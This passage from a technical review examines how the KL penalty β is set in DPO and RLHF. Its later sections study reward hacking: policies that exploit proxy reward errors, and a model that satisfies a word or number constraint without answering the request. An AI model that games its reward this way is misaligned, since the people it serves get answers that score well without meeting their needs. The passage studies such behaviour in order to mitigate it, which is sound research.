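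$$\beta_i = \beta_0\,[1 + \alpha(M_i - M_0)]$$

M₀ is a running average of the margins, to which each new batch contributes 10%. β is higher for pairs with above-average margins and lower for pairs with below-average ones. The parameter α sets how strongly β responds, and values between 0.6 and 1 usually worked best.

M_i measures what the model has learned so far, not how similar the two answers are. Every margin is zero when training starts, even if one answer is good and the other is gibberish.

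Wu and colleagues tried this rule on mixtures of the two datasets and rejected it. When 40% of the pairs were high-gap, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 29.2%, compared with 16.8% for DPO with a separate β for each pair. They found that the rule widened the spread of margins, because pairs with extreme margins got extreme values of β, which made some updates much too large.

The formula can make β negative. At α = 0.6, a pair whose margin is 3 below average gets a β of −0.08, and minimising the DPO loss with a negative β trains the model towards the rejected answer. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, raises the same problem with the batch version, although an average over many pairs is much less likely to fall so low.

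Wu and colleagues adopted a version that replaces M_i with the average margin of a batch, usually 64 pairs, and uses the resulting β for every pair in the batch. In the 40% mixture, this raised the win rate to 34.9%. When 10% of the pairs were high-gap, it scored 57.7%, compared with 50.2% for DPO and 49.2% for the per-pair rule.

Averaging removes most of the variation in β, though, because the average margin of 64 randomly chosen pairs varies only an eighth as much as individual margins. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 2 and α is 0.6, β will typically stay within about 15% of its baseline. Close and obvious pairs in the same batch also get the same β, so the method hardly affects how movement is divided between them.

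The other half of β-DPO does treat pairs differently. Before computing β, the algorithm keeps 80% of each batch, choosing pairs with probabilities that depend on

$$p(M_i) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(M_i - M_0)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where s is a running estimate of the standard deviation. A pair two standard deviations from the average has 14% of the selection weight of an average pair. Wu and colleagues intended this filter to remove pairs that are too obvious to be useful, at one end, and wrongly labelled pairs at the other.

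On the original HH data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with plain DPO won 51.5% of comparisons. The batch-level β alone raised this to 55.2%, the filter alone to 53.4%, and both together to 57.1%. With a 410-million-parameter model, most of the gain came from the filter. These differences are not large compared with the variation between settings. When Wu and colleagues replaced the running average M₀ with a constant of 5, 7 or 10, the win rate was about 56%, 53% and 57%, respectively.

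### A test for each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) returns to setting β for each pair. Its method, ε-DPO, checks whether a slightly different penalty would have made the model separate the two answers more clearly.

For each pair of answers, the test compares three models, trained with penalties of β/(1+ε), β and β/(1−ε), where ε is a small number. It computes the log of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's under each model. If this log ratio falls with each increase in the penalty, the pair gets the lowest of the three penalties. If it rises with each increase, the pair gets the highest. Otherwise the penalty stays at β.

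Training three models for every update would be far too expensive, so Lee and colleagues approximate two of them. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Let f_θ be the current model's logits and f_ref the reference model's. The approximations are

$$\text{lower penalty: } \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\varepsilon)f_\theta - \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \text{higher penalty: } \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\varepsilon)f_\theta + \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

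The first exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the second undoes a little of it. DPO already runs both models on every pair, so the test needs no extra runs.

If the approximation worked on whole answers, the formula for the ideal model π* implies that lowering the penalty from β to β/(1+ε) would multiply the log-ratio margin h by 1+ε, making a positive h larger and a negative h more negative. The test would then depend only on the sign of h. It would lower β for pairs on which the model has moved towards the preferred answer and raise it for pairs on which the model has moved towards the rejected one. Working token by token complicates this, because softmax rescales the probabilities at every token.

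After each update, the baseline β becomes the average of the values just used in the batch. This rule may matter more than the differences between pairs. Suppose ε is 0.01, and 70% of pairs get the lower penalty and 30% the higher one. Within a batch, the highest and lowest β differ by only 2%, but the baseline falls by about 0.4% per update, so after 200 updates it has dropped from 0.1 to 0.046 for every pair. Training with this same falling β for all pairs would show how much of the benefit comes from the decline in the baseline.

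ε-DPO did well on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general requests and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TR-DPO is a method that keeps a fixed β but updates the reference model during training, and SFT is the model before preference training.

| Method | Win rate, corrected for length | Uncorrected win rate |
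|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| TR-DPO, two versions | 42.8%, 43.5% | 47.2%, 46.8% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% |

Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. On MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark, ε-DPO and DPO both scored 8.0 out of 10.

A method that lets the model move further could also score well, so the comparison at equal KL is more relevant. Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic-HH with starting values of β from 0.01 to 0.5 and plotted win rate against KL. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. TR-DPO moved the model further than either but had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL. The plot shows how much each method gains from a given average movement, but not which prompts or users account for the gain.

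### Why the two methods move β in opposite directions

β-DPO lowers β when margins are small. When Lee and colleagues examined models trained with DPO, they found that the pairs whose β their own test would raise had smaller average margins than the pairs whose β it would lower. Yet both teams want the model to learn more from close or confusing pairs.

They can both have a point because β does two things in DPO. Suppose people prefer the first answer with probability p. The expected DPO loss is lowest when βh equals logit(p), which is log(p/(1−p)), so training aims for

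$$h^* = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

A lower β sets a more distant target. However, β also multiplies the gradient, which determines the size of each update. With p as the share of labels favouring the first answer, the average push on h is

$$\beta\,\big(p - \sigma(\beta h)\big)$$

which equals β(p − 0.5) at the start. A lower β therefore makes the model start more slowly towards a target that is further away.

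If 60% of labels on a pair favour the first answer, logit(p) is 0.405. At β = 0.1, the target is 4.05 and the initial push is 0.01. At β = 0.5, the target is lower, at 0.81, but the initial push is five times as strong, at 0.05. The table shows the log-ratio margin after different numbers of updates, assuming each update adds the current push to h.

| Updates | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
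| 100 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 3.70 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 4.05 | 0.81 |

The higher β gives more movement for about the first 90 updates and less after that. The 90 applies only to this example, since real updates change millions of parameters. Wu and colleagues' argument is about the target, while Lee and colleagues' is about the push. Lee and colleagues note that raising β increases the gradient on confusing pairs, and they suspect that the per-pair version of β-DPO failed because it gave those pairs too little weight.

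The optimizer is another reason the original low-gap experiment might not carry over to individual pairs. Wu and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If β is five times higher for every pair, Adam cancels most of the increase in push, leaving mainly the effect of the nearer target. If β is higher for only some of the pairs in a batch, those pairs contribute more to the combined update, and Adam doesn't cancel that difference. So a lower β could suit a dataset full of close pairs but be the wrong way to emphasise the close pairs in a mixed dataset.

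Changing β moves two measures of optimization pressure in opposite directions. Giving a group's examples a lower β reduces the penalty but also weakens the learning signal at first. Whether the model ends up moving more for that group depends on how long training lasts.

A β that differs between pairs also no longer works as a penalty on movement in the way it originally did. Suppose answers A, B and C to the same prompt have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A rule gives the two close pairs, A and B and B and C, a β of 0.1, and gives A and C a β of 0.2. The target for h is then 1/0.1 = 10 for each close pair and 2/0.2 = 10 for A against C. But log-ratio margins add up, so a model that meets the first two targets has a margin of 20 for A against C and can't meet the third. Giving each prompt its own β avoids this problem, because all comparisons between answers to that prompt then use the same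 β.

### Changing the target directly

Rho's method, Margin Adaptive DPO, keeps β fixed and changes the weight of each pair in the loss. The first step is to train an ordinary reward model on the preference data. Its reward margin, written m here, is available before the main training begins and doesn't change during it. The method then computes a coefficient that is above 1 for small margins and below 1 for large ones:

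$$c(m) = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}{1 + \frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(m-\tau)}}$$

The threshold τ is the margin at which c equals exactly 1. The coefficient approaches c_max as the margin shrinks and c_min as it grows, and λ sets how abrupt the change is. The DPO loss on each pair is then multiplied by

$$w(m) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma\big(c(|m|)\,m\big)}{\sigma(m)} & \text{if } m > -\tau\\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } m \le -\tau\end{cases}$$

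A negative m means that the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. Without the cap in the second line, the weight would grow exponentially as m became more negative. In a stress test, Rho reversed the labels of pairs with large margins until the reversed pairs made up 30% of the data. The gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the cap but stayed close to those of ordinary DPO with it.

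For pairs with margins below τ, the weights change the target from m/β to c(m)m/β. In the earlier example, 60% of labels favour the first answer, so m is 0.405 if the reward model is accurate. With c close to 4, the c_max that Rho used in the stress test, training moves the model towards the probabilities it would learn if 84% of labels favoured that answer, and the initial push is more than three times as strong. Rho's method therefore increases both the target and the push on close pairs, which no change in β can do.

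It does so by discounting labels. In this example, a label for the more popular answer gets a weight of 1.39, and one for the less popular answer gets 0.41. If the 40% who chose the less popular answer made a mistake, this helps clean up the data. If they wanted something else, each of their labels still counts less than a third as much as one from the majority.

The method affects obvious pairs much less than one would expect from the formula. For a correctly labelled pair, w never falls below one half, and a label that contradicts a margin above τ keeps its full weight. With a margin of 8 and τ at 7, even a coefficient of zero would lower the target for βh only from 8 to 7.3.

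Rho tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each pair of resulting summaries in both orders. Margin Adaptive DPO led DPO in net win rate (the share of wins minus the share of losses) by 31 to 35 points, depending on how much randomness Rho allowed in the model's writing, and led β-DPO by 2 to 11 points.

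Ablations showed that the gain came mostly from amplifying close pairs. Against the untrained model, plain DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45 points. The method had 48 to 52 with only the damping of obvious pairs, and 80 to 83 with only the amplification of close pairs. But the stress test defined "close" broadly, with τ set to 7, so even a pair on which the reward model predicts 99% agreement counted as low-margin. Part of the benefit may therefore come from sharpening nearly all preferences, not just the difficult ones. Rho acknowledges that the results cover one model family and one task.

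Other researchers have also moved away from adjusting β. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by β-DPO's first author, adapts the target margin for each pair. *AdaDPO* (2026) gives each pair its own coefficients for a different reason: DPO suppresses rejected answers faster than it promotes preferred ones.

### Online training

In online training, the model writes new answers and a reward function scores them, so a method can adjust the penalty for each answer. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, replace β in the loss with

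$$\beta_0 - A$$

where A is the answer's advantage over the others sampled for the same prompt. Answers that score well get a lower penalty, and those that score badly get a higher one. This method is called ADRPO.

For language models, Fan and colleagues used a β₀ of 0.04 and limited A in the penalty to between −0.04 and 0.04. GRPO's advantages usually fall far outside that range, like the +1.73 and −0.58 in the earlier example. ADRPO's penalty is therefore zero for almost every above-average answer and 0.08 for almost every below-average one, and it rarely varies with the size of the advantage.

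Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was trained to answer questions about recordings, using rewards that a program could check. It scored 68.6% before this training, 74.2% with ordinary GRPO and 76.0% with ADRPO. Halving the limits on A gave 76.1% and doubling them gave 75.7%. The small change from doubling is surprising, because doubling makes the penalty negative for good answers, which rewards the model for moving away from the reference.

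Fan and colleagues also trained two language models with about half a billion parameters each, using a learned reward model. They report that one of them reached a final reward five times that of GRPO. Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so the ratio is hard to interpret. ADRPO assumes that an answer with a high score is good. If the reward model gives a bad answer a high score, the method removes the penalty where it is most needed.

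Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, make the penalty on each token proportional to the absolute value of the advantage. Their penalty limits how far the model moves from the version that generated the answers, so it stabilises individual updates but doesn't keep the model near the original reference.

### Two feedback loops and a safety test

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, describes a method that relies on both of β's roles in DPO. DualLoop-DPO computes the penalty for a batch as

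$$\beta_{\text{total}} = \beta_{\text{base}}\,(1 + 4H)$$

where H is the batch's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is. An entropy of 0.5 triples β. This fast loop is meant to strengthen the push on uncertain examples, so it moves β in the same direction as ε-DPO. A slow loop adjusts β_base in the same way as the KL controllers described earlier, using a running average of the KL and a target of 0.04. If the KL is 50% too high, β_base rises by 0.5% per update.

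The slow loop raises β to restrain the model, while the fast loop raises it to speed up learning. A higher β can have either effect, depending on how far the model already is from its target on those examples.

Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 120 updates on about 300 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by language models. On new UltraFeedback prompts, two AI judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the original model 87% of the time and to DPO with a fixed β 86% of the time. The judges disagreed on how often it beat ε-DPO, with one preferring it 91% of the time and the other 64%.

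Chai then compared the safety of responses to 200 prompts from Anthropic-HH. Every DPO variant did worse than the model they all started from, and DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of its comparisons with that model. DualLoop-DPO beat the version with a fixed β 83% of the time and the one with a gradually changing β 80% of the time. The training data were about general helpfulness, and the slow loop responded only to average KL. Adjusting β by uncertainty improved the model on the kind of prompt it trained on but did not prevent a loss of safety elsewhere.

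### What makes a pair difficult?

A small margin can have several causes. The answers may differ in a subtle way that matters, or hardly differ at all. Someone may have clicked on the wrong answer. Or people may disagree, with strong preferences on both sides. Emphasising the pair makes sense when the difference is subtle but matters. In the other cases, it teaches the model noise or takes one side of a disagreement.

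Wu and colleagues found signs of mislabelling in their data. When they removed the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, the model improved more than when they removed the 20% with the smallest or 10% from each end. They describe these high-gradient pairs as having the smallest margins and being especially prone to reversed labels. In DPO, the model tends to rank the pairs with the largest gradients the wrong way round, so "smallest" includes negative margins. A per-pair version of β-DPO would give these pairs the lowest β, whereas ε-DPO tends to give them a higher one.

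*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal et al., 2025) offers more direct evidence about weak preferences. The method uses labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, and trains the model to give the pair with the stronger preference a larger margin than it currently gives the other pair. Only the pair with the stronger preference produces a gradient in each comparison.

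They built the comparisons in two ways. One matched every pair with two weaker ones, so that weak preferences received as much training as strong ones. The other drew pairs at random, so a pair weaker than 90% of the others was the stronger one in only 10% of its comparisons, and weak preferences received little training. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. The last column is the share of answers that a separate reward model scored higher than plain DPO's.

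| Training | Accuracy at predicting labels | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | |
| Equal attention to weak preferences | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| More attention to strong preferences | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The model trained with equal emphasis on weak and strong preferences predicted labels much better than the one trained mainly on strong preferences, but it wrote worse answers. It classified more weak pairs correctly but fewer strong ones, and Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noise. On a set of reasoning comparisons, its accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 76.4% for the other model. Both models still wrote better answers than one trained with plain DPO.

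Giving more weight to strong preferences did not reliably improve results either. When Chittepu and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by the difference between its two UltraFeedback ratings, the win rate against plain DPO was 53.7%. In a smaller experiment it was 50.7%, indistinguishable from no gain.

These results seem to conflict with Rho's, where amplifying close pairs produced most of the benefit. The two experiments used different datasets and judges, so they are not directly comparable. Unlike training on every weak preference as labelled, Rho's method also gives less weight to labels that contradict the reward model, so it may reduce the effect of labelling errors while amplifying close pairs. The experiments give some support to emphasising close pairs when there is an independent check on their labels, and little support otherwise.

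Chai tested whether uncertain examples were merely noisy by having an AI judge compare answers to 90 prompts three times. About 7% of its decisions changed, and the rate was similar for high- and low-entropy examples, which suggests that inconsistent judging did not cause the uncertainty. But this only tests whether one judge agrees with itself, and a perfectly consistent judge can still disagree with many people.

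Pooled preference data usually can't distinguish a weak shared preference from a divided population. Suppose 60% of labels favour answer A. Everyone might slightly prefer A and choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose A while 40% always choose B. The pooled reward margin is 0.405 in both cases. Repeated labels from the same people would tell the cases apart, because individuals would sometimes change their answers in the first but not in the second.

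When a population is divided, these methods differ in how they treat the minority. As the model moves towards A, the minority's labels start to look like errors. β-DPO's filter becomes more likely to discard them, and Margin Adaptive DPO reduces their weight, to 0.41 in the earlier example. ε-DPO tends to raise β on them, which slightly strengthens their influence. None of these methods uses information about who supplied a label, so a rule meant to measure how informative each example is can end up giving some people's preferences more weight than others'.

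The experiments don't measure how often this happens. Their results are average win rates and benchmark scores, mostly from AI judges, with no breakdown by user. A judge that shares the majority's taste will score a shift from a 60–40 split to an 84–16 split as an improvement, even though the 40% of users in the minority now get the answer they wanted less than half as often.

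## Holding the model back where the reward is unreliable

Most rules that set β for each example aim to help the model learn more from useful pairs. Other researchers start from errors in the proxy reward. They would let the model move far from the reference model where the reward is trustworthy and keep it close where the reward may be wrong.

### How over-optimization happens

Nobody can observe the true reward, so researchers usually simulate it. A large reward model stands in for human judgement, a smaller proxy learns from its choices, and the language model trains against the proxy. The large model then judges the results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarises Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. At the start, the judge preferred the model's summaries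 to human-written ones 15.7% of the time. During training with a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, this win rate peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0% by the end, while the proxy reward kept rising. The proxy's accuracy at ranking the model's own answers dropped towards 50%, the level of random guessing.

The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, so training that favours a high proxy reward favours large positive errors as well as good answers. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed across the reference model's answers. The ideal model then raises the average of each by that quantity's variance divided by β. If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, only a quarter of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. This is wasteful but harmless, since the true reward still rises as β falls.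 In the TL;DR experiment, however, the true reward fell because the proxy became less accurate as the model moved away from the reference model.

### When a KL limit fails

Even a strict KL limit can fail if the errors are sometimes enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve:

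$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{st}\,P(X>t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s>0$$

Suppose the proxy reward overrates the reference model's answers by more than t with probability 1/t². A model that raises this probability to 1/t gains at least about 1 in expected proxy reward, because the error adds more than t to the reward for a fraction 1/t of its answers. With t at 1,000, the probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, which takes 0.006 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. With t at a million, the same gain takes about 0.00001 nats. The model can therefore gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no movement, while nearly all its answers stay the same and the average true reward hardly changes. If the rewards instead had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, 0.006 nats could raise the expected reward by at most 0.11.

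Kwa and colleagues named the problem after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They expect that neither a KL cap nor a controller with a KL target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, would prevent it, because a model at its KL limit can still raise its score by making rare errors more extreme. But they also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper bound, lowering β towards zero raises the true reward without limit. They doubt that the error is independent of the true reward in practice.

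Current reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used the Starling reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for strings of tokens that Starling would overrate. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would take 13.35 nats and raise the expected reward by less than 0.03. For now, catastrophic Goodhart is a concern for future rewards, and a developer can rule it out by bounding the reward above and below.

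Another remedy is to change how the penalty measures distance. The χ² divergence averages the ratio π/π_ref over the trained model's answers and subtracts one, so it punishes large increases in rare answers much more heavily than KL does. In the example above, both moves have a χ² of about 1, however large t is. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to connect the strength of the penalty to the quality of the proxy. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward across the reference model's answers, and s is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, their theory suggests penalising the square root of χ² with a coefficient of

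$$s\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

A correlation of 0.95 gives a coefficient of 0.31s, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.87s. Laidlaw and colleagues set one coefficient for a whole task, but applying the same reasoning to each slice would put a heavier penalty on slices with a weaker correlation. In their language-model experiment, the median true reward was 16.4 before training and 9.2 after training without a penalty. It was 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a χ² penalty, so using a penalty mattered far more than which one was used. Measuring r on each slice would require the true reward, which the developer doesn't have.

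### Making movement cost more where the scores are noisy

A developer can roughly estimate a reward's reliability by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, base a constraint on this idea. They assume that the estimated reward of each answer y to a prompt x equals its true reward plus a Gaussian error with variance σ²(x, y), independent of the errors on other answers.

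Let d(x, y) be the change in an answer's probability, π minus π_ref. The estimated improvement from training is the sum of d times the estimated reward. Its average is the true improvement, and its variance is the sum of d²σ². Moving probability to or from an answer with a noisy score therefore makes the estimate of the improvement noisier. Banerjee and colleagues cap that noise:

$$\sum_{x,y} \sigma^2(x,y)\,\big(\pi(y|x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon$$

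Answers with noisy scores use up the allowance ε faster. In a second version of the constraint, σ² multiplies the log-ratio inside the KL divergence. When all answers to a prompt have the same variance, the solution is the standard one with βσ² in place of β, so doubling the variance doubles the penalty for moving away from the reference model on that prompt.

The 2025 paper gives the solution as π_ref times exp(R̂/(βσ²)), where R̂ is the estimated reward and σ² is its variance. This goes wrong when the variance differs between answers to the same prompt, because adding 5 to every reward would then change the model, even though comparisons can't determine where zero is. The October 2026 version, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, avoids this by subtracting a variance-weighted average of the prompt's rewards before dividing by σ².

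The later version also contains the main theoretical argument for selective restraint. It defines risk as the probability that the trained model has no higher true reward than the reference model, and proves that the variance-weighted constraint minimises this risk among small updates. For such updates, the risk depends only on the update's direction, not its size. Raising β everywhere makes the update smaller but does not change its direction, so the risk stays the same.

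Reward models disagree more on some tasks than on others. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings to score answers from 1 to 20. The variance across models in the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers averaged 2.37 on chat prompts, 1.56 on safety prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. Using the same β for every task does not account for this 26-fold difference between chat and reasoning.

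In the 2025 experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 models with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-aware method for each of seven combinations of language model and reward. Average true reward was statistically indistinguishable between the two methods. For GPT-2, 29% of the models trained with PPO did worse than the reference, compared with 5% of those trained with the variance-aware method. In one of the Mistral combinations, the gap was much smaller, at 48% and 41%. In the 2026 version, the risk for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at the loosest limit on movement was 64% with PPO and 5% with the new method. For a smaller Pythia model it was 38% and 25%, and under tight limits the two methods hardly differed.

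The guarantee weakens when the reference model strongly favours a few answers, as language models do. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, weighting KL by variance cut the risk from 19% to 6% when the reference model gave every answer equally often. With the most lopsided reference model, it cut the risk only from 41% to 37%.

### Deflating the reward

A developer can also leave the penalty alone and lower the uncertain rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to take off. Suppose the developer's beliefs about an answer's reward form a distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β for each nat of difference between them. The worst the adversary can do is

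$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this simplifies to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The general formula connects several rules that engineers already use to combine an ensemble of reward models. It approaches the average score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. The Gaussian case matches a common rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance, and it sets that multiple to 1/(2β).

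The Gaussian shortcut can score an answer far too low. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and two score it at −2, so the mean is 1.2 and the variance 2.56. At β = 0.1 the exact formula gives −1.8, while the shortcut gives −11.6, far below the lowest score from any model. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the estimated variance at 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical. In the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, subtracting 0.1 times the variance reduced the risk very little, from 64% to 62% for the Qwen model at the loosest limit.

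Uncertainty alone does not require pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, μ + σ²/(2β), from a Bayesian treatment of the same beliefs. A developer who cared only about the expected value of the usual objective would use μ and ignore the variance, because that objective is linear in the reward. Pessimism makes sense for someone who would give up some average reward to avoid bad mistakes, or who suspects μ is too high on the answers training will favour.

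### Two prompts with the same expected reward

Suppose two prompts each have two answers, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often. B's reward is known to be 0. A's estimated reward is 1 on both prompts, but the estimate's variance is 0.1 on the well-measured prompt and 0.8 on the poorly measured one. The table compares four rules, with the well-measured prompt first in each pair of values. The last two columns cover both prompts together, assuming independent Gaussian errors.

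| Rule | A's share | Movement (nats) | Expected gain | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 88%, 88% | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| β = 1 | 73%, 73% | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.46 | 1.8% |
| β = 0.5, pessimistic reward | 86%, 60% | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.07% |
| β proportional to variance (0.5 and 4) | 88%, 56% | 0.33, 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.04% |

Doubling β for both prompts reduces the expected gain by about two-fifths without changing the chance of a loss. Deflating the reward reduces the expected gain by the same amount but cuts the chance of a loss by a factor of more than 20.

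The extra safety applies only to the two prompts taken together. On the poorly measured prompt, A has a 13% chance of being the worse answer, and in that case any movement towards A is a mistake. Caution makes the mistake smaller but no less likely. It also cuts this prompt's expected gain from 0.38 to 0.10, compared with 0.23 under the higher common β. If different people send the two prompts, those who send the poorly measured one bear most of the loss in expected gain that comes with the protection.

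The two cautious rules can also give different results. If B's reward were as uncertain as A's, the pessimistic formula would subtract the same amount from both and change nothing, while the variance-weighted penalty would still hold the model back. Lowering β also strengthens the pessimism. Below β = 0.4, the deduction on the poorly measured prompt exceeds A's lead, and the model moves towards B even though A is the better choice.

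### Selective restraint against a higher β for everyone

To avoid training an ensemble, Ono and colleagues ask how easily a small change in a single reward model would flip the sign of an answer's advantage, and with it the direction of the update. For answer j, their method, SignCert-PO, computes

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}, \qquad \rho_j = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

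A_j is the advantage of answer j, h_j is the vector that the reward model's final layer takes as input for that answer, and h̄ is the average of h over the answers sampled for the same prompt. Δ_j is the smallest change in the final layer's weights that would flip the sign of A_j. The method multiplies the advantage by ρ_j, so answers with a small advantage or an h_j far from h̄ count for less. It chooses ε so that a set share of each batch, between 10% and 50%, gets a negative weight, which reverses the direction in which those answers push the model.

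On TL;DR, the Pythia model trained with SignCert-PO finished with a win rate of 60.0%, against 21.0% for plain GRPO at the same β of 0.01. Ono and colleagues chose that β for plain GRPO because it gave the best win rate of the six values they tried, from 0 to 0.2. Higher values held the model closer to the reference, but true reward never peaked as high as it did with SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO still needed some penalty, since true reward collapsed with both methods at β = 0.001.

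Much of the 39-point difference comes from SignCert-PO avoiding plain GRPO's late collapse. Plain GRPO peaked at 55.8%, so a developer who stopped it there would end up only about four points behind SignCert-PO. Finding that peak takes a trustworthy judge, which real developers don't have, although Ono and colleagues also used their judge to choose the settings for every method, including SignCert-PO. The advantage varied a lot between models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same task, plain GRPO scored 66.9% and SignCert-PO 66.0%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, plain GRPO lowered that model's score from 37.8% to 26.9%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6%.

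In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison with a higher β. They studied requests with a constraint that a program can check, such as a required number of words. The program doesn't check whether the response answers the request. Asked for an explanation that contained exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with little more than five numbers and got full marks.

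Their method, CALIF, detects such replies by using the reference model to measure how probable a response is given the request without the constraint. A response earns a small bonus if it satisfies a constraint and its probability lies between those of two answers the reference model wrote earlier, one with the constraint and one without. A response more probable than the unconstrained answer earns no bonus, because rewarding high probability directly taught the model to repeat itself at great length.

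The table gives results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another language model rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Program's reward, β = 0.001 | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Program's reward, β = 0.05 | 23.0% | 3.98 |
| CALIF, β = 0.001 | 28.8% | 4.01 |

The higher β preserved quality by preventing nearly all the learning, whereas CALIF preserved quality while keeping about a third of the original gain in constraint satisfaction. Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across five model configurations.

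CALIF corrects a known gap in the reward and doesn't estimate uncertainty, so it also supports the rival view that developers should repair the reward instead of limiting how far training moves the model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad reward without improving the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself cautious by training it to give low scores to a language model that is trained to earn high ones.

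### Who gets held back

Holding the model back where reward estimates are uncertain could most affect people who have given little feedback. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) studies groups that each have their own reward model. Apart from a regularisation term, its bound on a group's estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the group's number of comparisons, so the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. If one group supplies 95% of the data and another 5%, the smaller group's reward estimates have about 19 times the variance.

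A penalty proportional to variance would then be 19 times as high for the smaller group. Suppose both groups prefer one of two equally likely answers by the same margin of 1, and the larger group has a β of 0.1. The model would move 0.69 nats from the reference model for the larger group and 0.03 nats for the smaller one. This would do little harm to people whose needs the reference model already meets, but it would leave others badly served, and their lack of feedback might be part of the reason the reference model doesn't meet their needs.

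This objection is an inference from the formulas. No published experiment appears to have compared how far cautious training moves a model for groups with a lot of feedback and groups with little. The closest evidence concerns scarce feedback without extra caution. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated a majority that wanted positive film reviews and a minority that wanted concise ones. They learned a reward for each group and trained the model for whichever group was worse off. The smaller the minority's share of the data, the worse the model served it, and the minority needed about 20% of the data to come close to parity. The harm came from inaccurate rewards, so removing the caution might move the model further in the wrong direction for the people with the least data.

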